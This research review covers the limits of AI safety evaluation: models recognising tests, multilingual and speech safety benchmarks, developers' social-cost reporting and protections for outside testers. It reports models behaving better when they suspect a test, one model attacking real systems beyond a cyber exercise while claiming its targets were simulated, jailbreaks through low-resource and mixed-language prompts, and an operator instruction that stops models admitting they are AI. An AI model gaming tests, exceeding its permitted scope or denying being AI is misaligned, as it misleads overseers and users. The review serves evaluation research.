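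A third method uses the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The team averaged the differences in internal activity between paired prompts to get a direction, then measured where new prompts fell along it. In all six open models they studied, this separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network, though reporting only the best of many layers somewhat overstates the method's performance.

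The internal signal hardly agreed with what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, and the prompts with the most test-like internal signal were not reliably the ones where the model mentioned a test. In four of the six models, the signal correlated with these mentions no better than a random direction did. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned tests more often, so the signal is somehow related to recognition. But an evaluator who uses only one of these methods can easily miss what another would find.

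### Why recognition weakens a result

A test supports a prediction about use only if the model behaves similarly in both. Suppose that a model misbehaves at one rate when it treats a situation as a test and at another when it treats it as real. Then:

rate in use − rate in test = (p − q) × (u − t)

Here p is the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and q is the share of real cases that it treats as tests. The model misbehaves at rate t in cases it treats as tests and at rate u in cases it treats as real.

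Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests as tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test. If it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes it is being tested and 5% when it doesn't, its misbehaviour rate will be about 1.2% in the test and 4.8% in use. If its belief made no difference to how often it misbehaved, the two rates would be the same, however good it was at spotting tests. This is a strong argument against treating recognition as proof of a failed test, because recognition distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour.

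A high p also leaves the evaluator with little direct evidence of how the model behaves when it takes the situation to be real. If the model treats 96% of 1,000 test runs as tests, only 40 runs provide that evidence. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the results would still be compatible with a true misbehavior rate of 7% in situations it takes to be real.

The 96% in this example comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may consider this possibility without acting on it, so the true p could be much lower than 96%.

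Anthropic's own figure is closer to what the formula needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, for which investigators used internal readouts to review transcripts from automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic says the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should "behave as if the consequences may be real".

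cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates which way the awareness pushes behaviour, or how far. The objection is fair. A choice shaped by awareness could be a safer action, a riskier one or a harmless remark, and a reader who knows only that 43% of transcripts contain such a choice can't correct the audit's results in either direction. At least one evaluator has gone further. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

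### Does recognition change behaviour?

Models sometimes behave better when they are told they are being tested, which can make them look safer than they are. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts agents to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

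peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used one task. The added line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. Kouremetis had already found that warnings against cheating reduce it in many models, with no need for the model to draw any conclusion about a test. A third version of the task, with a line saying that a customer will rely on the honest result, would help separate the two explanations.

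How often a model refuses also seems to depend on the kind of test it recognises. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of safety. Some requests may be blatant enough to provoke both suspicion and refusal, so the suspicion may not have caused the refusals.

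To check, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. In the paper's main comparison, the refusal rate differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its results passage, the safety sentences increased compliance, but according to its discussion, they increased refusal. The discussion is probably right because it fits the rest of the paper, but anyone relying on the causal claim should check the data first.

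Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how alignment training affects models, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that Gemini did not reliably behave better in scenarios it recognised as artificial. When it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game, it did more unethical things. Such a test would overstate how dangerous the model is, unless the model also mistakes real situations for games.

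Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The belief in a simulation that it expressed in writing may therefore have been as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them.

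In four other incidents, the evaluators unintentionally misled the model about its test environment. Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into real systems after evaluators told them they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

These cases are a good reason to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because it may depend on that recognition.

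### Tests built from real usage

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, evaluators can base tests on real user behaviour. AISI's RealityTest, for example, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, with questions based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. Taking the wording from users rather than from a researcher's guess helps validity whether or not the model recognises the test.

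Another method is to take a recorded conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations and found that the original model's style still affected how test-like the conversations looked. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the new model where possible, which a developer can do more easily than an outsider.

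A replay tests only one reply at a time, because the recorded user can't respond to the new answer. It therefore misses the misunderstandings that Bean and colleagues found. Agents are harder to replay because it isn't safe to let them repeat real actions such as bank transfers. The evaluator has to simulate the bank, and the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Samples of real usage can also miss the rarest dangers. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no example about nine times out of ten, so evaluators will still have to invent scenarios for such cases. They can measure how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running each scenario in two matched versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and publishing both rates. The difference would estimate u − t, which is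 missing from the published figures for Mythos 5.2.

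## Languages, cultures and media beyond English text

Most safety tests are in English. Of the 195 safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, 165 (85%) are only in English. A 2025 review cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that 113 of 144 safety datasets (78%) were English only. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing.

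Medical benchmarks and rankings based on users' votes also favor English. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counted 56 medical benchmarks, of which 45 use English and 17 use Chinese. Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi each appear in only a handful. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two answers. English made up 76.3% of the sample, although only an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

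### Many languages, few tests in each

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks. Together they contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages, but most of the languages get very little testing. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task in the audit, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three. For languages in the lowest resource class, translation and text classification make up 54% of the evaluations and safety makes up 1%.

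A language is called "low-resource" when it has little digital text and few digital tools, regardless of how many people speak it. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) points out that researchers commonly put Bengali in this group, although it has about 230 million native speakers.

The audit says that 36–37% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but it also gives their number as 48 of 219, which is 22%. It found only about 25 pairings of a language with a safety dataset, which must understate how many exist. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes three safety benchmarks that have 10, 12 and 17 languages, or 39 pairings in total. Safety tests in low-resource languages are still scarce. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed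 mainly target these languages, whereas nine of the ten capability benchmarks they included for comparison do. Researchers evidently know how to build tests in these languages but have seldom built them for safety.

### What a translated test misses

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to fill the gap. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of dataset-language pairs use material translated from English, while native authors wrote the material for 36%.

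Some translations are poor. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked a multilingual safety dataset one language at a time. The Hausa part fell below the quality threshold that the dataset's creators had set, a failure hidden by a claim about the whole dataset. The Swahili part, produced by the same process, passed comfortably.

A fluently translated safety test can still cover the wrong harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translator working from an American list of household poisons would not produce a question about those products. Onuoha and colleagues found that the datasets they studied had no natively written items on self-harm or sexual content in either of two groups of African languages.

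People also write to chatbots in ways that translators don't. They use dialect, spell one language in another's script, or switch languages mid-sentence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says all three can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues review, prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time.

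Translated tests can also be compromised from the start. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on the English version of a test inflates its scores on the translations too. Checks for this kind of leakage are less reliable in low-resource languages because they depend on another model to paraphrase the questions well.

### A poem that is free in one country

The correct answer to a prompt sometimes depends on the country. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which a group of government AI institutes encountered this problem. One of the prompts on intellectual property involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016 under a rule of 50 years after the author's death. British copyright lasts for 70 years after death, which protects the poem there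 until the end of 2035.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots for the full text. One prints it and the other refuses.

| | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prints the poem | Unsafe: it copies a protected work | Correct |
| Chatbot refuses | Correct | Overcautious: anyone may copy the poem |

The same English question can have different correct answers in two countries, so a test has to specify a country as well as a language. In one joint test, the translator wrote the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong, but the annotator judged the answers by the laws and customs that Hong Kong immigrants face in Canada.

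### One safety test in ten languages

The joint test is the most careful recent attempt to measure how much safety depends on language. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated some or all of these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model and human annotators judged the answers, and the human verdicts took precedence.

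On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. Jailbreaks lowered acceptance the most, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

The two models were not always safest in English. On privacy, they did about 8% and 14% worse in English than in their best other language. Luck may explain part of this gap, because the comparison uses the best of several languages on only 148 prompts. The testers also ran each language once and used few annotators.

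Poor language skills can make a model look safe. One French prompt contained a question in a simple cipher, which the model was supposed to avoid answering. The model passed because it decoded the question wrongly. Another problem is that one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, which may be harmless but is no use to someone who reads only Chinese. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that most multilingual safety tests check only whether a model refuses, so they miss cases where it quietly accepts a dangerous premise. The Farsi results include a similar case. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only gently in Farsi, saying that girls could benefit from education. Both answers were acceptable under the guidelines.

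The judge model was also unreliable, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These figures probably include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, since the French team found 8.3% disagreement overall but 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. This makes a model look safer than it is, and a tester who doesn't speak the language can't detect it.

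### Has the difference narrowed?

Nobody has shown that the safety gap between languages has narrowed, because the older and newer results come from different tests. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) also found a large safety gap between English and other languages in ChatGPT. The joint test found much smaller differences, but it used other models and mostly ordinary requests instead of attacks.

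In *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), the AISI benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI, language explained only 1–3% of the variation in results. This is the most encouraging result from newer models, but the languages tested were English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French, which all have far more digital text than Hausa. The benchmark also tests one simple behaviour, so it can't rule out a gap between languages in how models handle medical advice or weapons.

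Developers' own reports don't settle the question. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety results for four: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya. Rerunning the joint test on current models would help. Its prompts are public, but developers may have trained on them, so the testers should add new ones. They should also report fluency alongside safety, because better language skills could widen the gap. A model that could not follow a dangerous request in Telugu last year may be able to this year.

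### Images, speech and video

Tests that go beyond text are even rarer. Of Mustafa and Wu's 37 benchmarks, 34 use text alone. The exceptions are MuTox, which covers toxic speech in 30 languages; Lingua-SafetyBench, which pairs images with text in ten; and BharatBench, a capability benchmark for Indian languages that includes speech and images. None of the safety benchmarks tests video. Mustafa and Wu searched for work on languages, so they would probably have missed a video test in English. But *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the vast majority of more than 200 known safety evaluations deal with text.

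Image benchmarks can also be less international than they look. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes one that covers 199 languages, spoken by 70% of the world's population, but has only 70 images. Some others show scenes from many cultures but have questions only in English, so they can't test whether a model that recognises a Nigerian wedding can also discuss it in Yoruba.

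Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as accent, hesitation and tone. Gausen and colleagues note that existing safety tests for speech mostly check the content of answers and rely heavily on synthetic voices. Live calls also add interruptions and time pressure. AISI has begun to look at this area, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of voice AI.

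Some harms arise only when media are combined. The question "Which of these should I mix to clean the bath?" is harmless on its own, and so is a photograph of bleach beside an acidic cleaner, but a careless answer to the two together could lead someone to produce poisonous gas. "I've lost my phone, please send money" is an ordinary message until a scammer plays it in a clone of a daughter's voice. Tests that check text, images and sound separately would miss both harms.

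A test for such harms can present each part alone and then both together, and count the cases where the model fails only on the pair. But fifty sentences and fifty pictures make 2,500 pairs, most of them meaningless, so people have to choose which ones to test. They would have to choose again for each country, because household products and gestures differ.

### How RealityTest works

RealityTest deals with two of these gaps, language and speech, by collecting its questions from people. Gausen and colleagues first surveyed 503 UK adults and read 50 Reddit threads to find out when people are unsure whether they are talking to a machine. The three situations that stood out were customer service, deception such as romance scams, and long conversations with AI companions.

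The team then gave such scenarios to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a machine. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in the five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked personal questions ("Are you married?"), requested something a machine might be unable to do, or changed the subject.

To test a model, the evaluator gives it a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and a short conversation that ends with one of the collected questions. Another model then classifies the reply as an admission of being AI, a dodge or a claim to be human, and only an admission counts as correct. The main results use only the direct questions, because their right answer is least open to dispute.

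| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 17 | 6 |
| Rate of admission, lowest to highest model | 8–92% | 10–57% |
| Variation explained by the wording of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Variation explained by the choice of model | 18% | 10% |

The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, so a test with a few standard questions could rank models wrongly. Adding "Never say you are AI" to the operator's instructions cut the rate at which the best-performing models admitted to being AI to between 3% and 27%, so a high score for a model doesn't guarantee that a product built on it will be honest.

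The four models tested in both text and speech admitted to being AI between one and ten percentage points less often in speech. The spoken questions differed from the written ones, so the medium may not be the cause. The speech test also uses recordings instead of live calls.

RealityTest covers languages better than it covers cultures. Native or fluent speakers supplied every question, but the team machine-translated the scenarios, which came from British survey answers and English-language threads. A type of scam common in India but unknown in Britain would probably be missing. Repeating the survey in each country would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

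### Three remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have native speakers write the tests. RealityTest suggests that wages need not be an obstacle, although cost is the usual objection. It paid participants £12 an hour, so it would have spent about £4,700 even if each of the 784 had taken half an hour. Finding the people is harder. Mustafa and Wu report that benchmarks for low-resource languages often need several institutions and outside funding, and experts must still decide which answers are safe.

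A stronger objection is that native tests are hard to compare. If Hausa and Korean speakers write different questions, a lower score in Hausa may mean only that the Hausa questions were harder. Test makers can reduce this problem by using a shared set of carefully adapted questions to compare languages and a local set to test for local harms. They can then report the two scores separately.

Regional groups can spread the work and keep the expertise in one place. Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, has produced several benchmarks, and other teams have built safety tests for Southeast Asia. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) presents a test and a safety filter for Taiwanese Mandarin, on the grounds that detecting harm there takes local knowledge. But developers rarely use what such groups make. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that AfroBench, IrokoBench and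 the Indian benchmark MILU were almost entirely absent from the 23 model releases. A regulator or large buyer could change that by asking developers for results on these benchmarks.

Tests written by models could cover many countries quickly. Contreras describes a tool from his own company, Aymara, that takes a written policy, has a model write prompts meant to make a chatbot break it, and has another model grade the answers. He used it to test 20 models on ten general policies, with 25 prompts for each. Average scores ranged from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A hospital or a ministry could use its own rules instead.

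*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to local regulation. GPT-5 extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages. Models then wrote requests that broke each rule and similar requests that didn't, adding local institutions and customs to make them harder to tell apart. The resulting test covers safety filters in 13 settings, with separate versions for France and French-speaking Canada. Its method could handle a case like *The Waste Land* if the documents included copyright law.

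But the method needs regulations to start from, and none of the 13 settings is in an African language other than Arabic. A rule may also protect a government more than its citizens, in which case a high score would show obedience rather than safety. Five models set the labels, and Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four agreed. This filter removes many mistakes, but also the disputed cases where local judgement matters most. Human annotators agreed with the labels on the remaining items only 81.6% of the time.

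Generated questions also resemble one another. Gausen and colleagues measured an average distance in meaning of 0.85 between people's questions and 0.53 between those in a machine-written set. Since wording strongly affected the models' answers, a generated test could give a precise score for a narrow band of questions that few people ask. A reasonable compromise is to generate draft questions for every rule, then pay local speakers to rewrite a sample of them in their own words. If models score much worse on the rewritten questions, the generated ones are too easy to rely on in that language.

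## Social costs, published results and access for outside evaluators

Even tests in every language and medium would miss the costs that don't appear in a model's answers, such as the electricity used in training and the pay of the people who label the data. The 2023 DeepMind survey found few evaluations of these costs. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much developers and outsiders publish about them and about more familiar subjects such as bias.

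The team read 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 sources that came out after release, mostly third-party papers and leaderboards. They scored the detail of the reporting on seven dimensions, using this scale:

- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- 2: a concrete result with little about the method
- 3: enough about the method to understand the result and perhaps repeat it

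A report could also score 1 for environmental and financial costs by stating which chips were used or how long training took, because a reader could use this information to estimate the costs.

| Dimension | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 |
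| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

Of the 186 release reports, 15 (8.06%) mention working conditions, and the team found no third-party results on them. Across the seven dimensions, two thirds of the scores for release reports are zero. The figures for environmental and financial costs overstate how much is reported, because a report that just names a chip counts towards both.

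### How large is the gap between developers and outsiders?

Developers' results average 0.77 for detail, and third parties' results average 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the team collected the results. They included release reports regardless of content, so a report could score zero on all seven dimensions. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of topics such as bias and carbon, so a paper that didn't evaluate bias added no zero to the bias scores. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers from these searches, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method.

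The study's figures allow a fairer comparison. The 0.77 combines release reports, which average about 0.56, with results that developers published later, which average about 2. Where a release report covers a dimension at all, its average score is about 1.7. Outsiders still give more detail than either the later results or the release reports that cover a dimension, but the difference is between half a point and one point instead of nearly two.

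Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences such as the year and the type of organisation. In this model, developers report less detail than third parties on six dimensions. Reuel and colleagues claim all seven in the main text, but the seventh, labour, has no third-party results to compare. The model can't correct for how the team found the third-party papers either.

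The scores are consistent, since pairs of annotators agreed exactly on 85% of the 390 items that both scored. But they measure how detailed a report is rather than how good the evaluation was, so even a full account of the stereotyping test that paired "Norwegian" with "salmon" could earn a 3. Outsiders' high average also depends heavily on sensitive content, which makes up half of their results, and they average only about 1 on financial costs. The number of zeros in release reports is therefore the more useful finding, because a buyer who reads such a report will usually find nothing about most of these subjects.

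### A decline, and a partial rebound

Reuel and colleagues report that environmental disclosure fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Combining their quarterly scores by year gives a slightly different result.

| Year of release | Models | Environment | Bias | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
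| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Most of the decline in environmental reporting had happened by 2023, and a second drop followed in 2025. New developers joined the field during these years, so the averages don't prove that any one company became more secretive, but some did. Meta, for example, described its bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

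In the third quarter of 2025, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy reporting from 0 to 0.64. Environmental reporting fell again, from 0.27 to 0.18, and labour reporting stayed at zero. The quarter includes only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the rise.

### The reasons developers give

The team interviewed ten people about the gaps: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help a product sell, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive content gets more attention because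 an abusive chatbot damages a company's reputation.

Other interviewees blamed a lack of staff and good methods. This is a fair explanation for privacy, where tests for leaked personal data are still difficult, but not for the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had managed before. Reuel and colleagues also attribute the lack of reporting on labour partly to missing methods, but their own appendix lists three established standards for judging such work, and developers could publish hourly wages without any new method.

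The researchers recruited the ten interviewees through their contacts, and a sample this small can't show how common each reason is. Still, the admissions of deliberate silence are credible because the company employees who made them had little to gain.

### Which facts outsiders can find for themselves

| Fact | Can an outsider measure it? |
|---|---|
| Stereotyped or abusive answers | Yes, with ordinary access to the model |
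| Worse answers in some languages or accents | Yes, with ordinary access |
| Memorised personal data | Partly; knowing the training data makes it much easier |
| Electricity used per answer | Yes, if the model's weights (its trained numbers) are public |
| Electricity and water used in training | No, though chip type and training time allow an estimate of the electricity |
| Cost of development | No, beyond a rough estimate |
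| Number, location and pay of data workers | Only in part, by finding and interviewing workers |

The third-party results reflect these limits. Reuel and colleagues found 18 environmental results for models from Alibaba, which had released the weights of all its models in the study. They found no environmental results for models from Anthropic, which had not released any weights.

Even the developer may lack some of the facts needed to estimate carbon emissions. One interviewee complained that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal the postcode of a data centre. Location matters because emissions per unit of electricity vary greatly between power grids. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, which estimated in 2024 that training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted between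 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The upper energy figure is a third higher than the lower one, but the upper carbon figure is 150 times the lower. The wide carbon range could reflect uncertainty about where the electricity came from. A duty to disclose emissions would therefore work better if it also applied to the companies that own the data centres.

### Who needs which facts?

Two recent studies consulted experts about reporting, and the people who bear these costs had little say in either. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who build or evaluate models, but nobody as a data worker or as a neighbour of a data centre. One interviewee, at a non-profit, called for ways for people without technical training to describe their experiences. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) consulted 49 experts about reporting faults in AI systems, and all of them came from organisations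 such as developers, universities and security agencies.

Researchers therefore have to infer some of what affected groups need. A data worker would want to compare pay, protections and exposure to disturbing material between employers. A town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know how much water and electricity the centre would use locally, which a company's worldwide total doesn't show. People at risk of discrimination need results for their own group in the setting where they encounter the system, such as a job application. Surveys of these groups could find needs that researchers have missed, and would cost little compared with training a model.

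The evidence about buyers is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that developers who sell mainly to businesses disclose considerably more than other developers. Business customers may ask more questions before they sign, but these developers may also have less to hide. Buyers need results for the exact version on sale, in a form they can compare with results for rival products.

Regulators need evidence they can check, including the method and the raw results. Developers who receive fault reports told Longpre and colleagues that, for a similar purpose, they need to know the model, its version, the product or connection through which the person used it, and the person's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

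### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover the energy and water used and carbon emitted in the final training run, the pay and protection of data workers, and the company's policy on legal action against outside testers, among other topics. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

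The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers changed the questions and made several stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would be about 49.

Companies' cooperation also affects the score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The team compiled the information for six of the 13 companies itself and may have missed things that a company would have pointed out. A buyer would miss them too, so the low score is fair for a buyer's purposes.

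The index gives one point for each question, so disclosing a company's organisation chart counts as much as disclosing how it pays data workers. It also measures openness rather than conduct, so a company could earn the point on labour by disclosing that it pays very badly. For anyone concerned with a particular social cost, the answers to the relevant questions are more useful than the total.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

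Someone who checks whether a chatbot will give racist or dangerous answers has to ask for them, which may break the company's terms of use. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had done so and that leading companies' terms still prohibited safety research. Testers risked losing their accounts or being sued.

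In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Some companies already offered one for security research, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that these protections didn't cover research on safety and trustworthiness. They could therefore protect a tester who found a way to steal passwords but not one who found that a chatbot marked down job applicants with foreign names. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

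In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that organisations that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* compares it to a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers. That policy covers research on anyone's system, whereas HackerOne's framework binds only organisations that choose to adopt it.

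*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting only testers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. These conditions seem a reasonable way to keep criminals from claiming to be researchers. But in a dispute, someone would decide afterwards whether the tester had met them. A graduate student without a lawyer may decide that testing is too risky, especially if the company makes that decision. An independent arbiter would help, and companies could agree to one by contract without waiting for a law.

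### One report for many recipients

Researchers who find a flaw often don't know where to send it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Developers showed little sign of passing reports on to competitors, so someone who finds a trick that works on four companies' chatbots has to fill out four forms or leave some companies uninformed.

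Their alternative, FLARE-AI, starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even sending the evidence could be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required and up to 30 are available, a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail. The system then produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should get it.

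FLARE-AI is a public demonstration, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. Nobody has yet shown that the system increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. It also doesn't produce submissions in the format a particular regulator requires, which limits its use for meeting legal duties to report serious incidents.

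Its definition of a flaw covers unwanted effects from using a system. This includes bias in a hiring tool but not low pay for the people who labelled its data, because that harm occurs before anyone uses the tool. Data workers would need a separate channel for reporting such harms, probably one that protects them from their employers.

### Deeper access for independent evaluators

Governments have obtained more access than most researchers. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with institutes that test foundation models. The American institute has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and a June 2026 presidential order created a voluntary framework for testing frontier models.

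This access is mainly for finding extreme dangers. Reuel and colleagues read reports by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded the reports because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. An evaluator can't learn what data workers are paid from access to a model with its safeguards switched off. Checking wages would require contracts, payroll records and private interviews with workers, and checking energy claims would require meter readings or bills.

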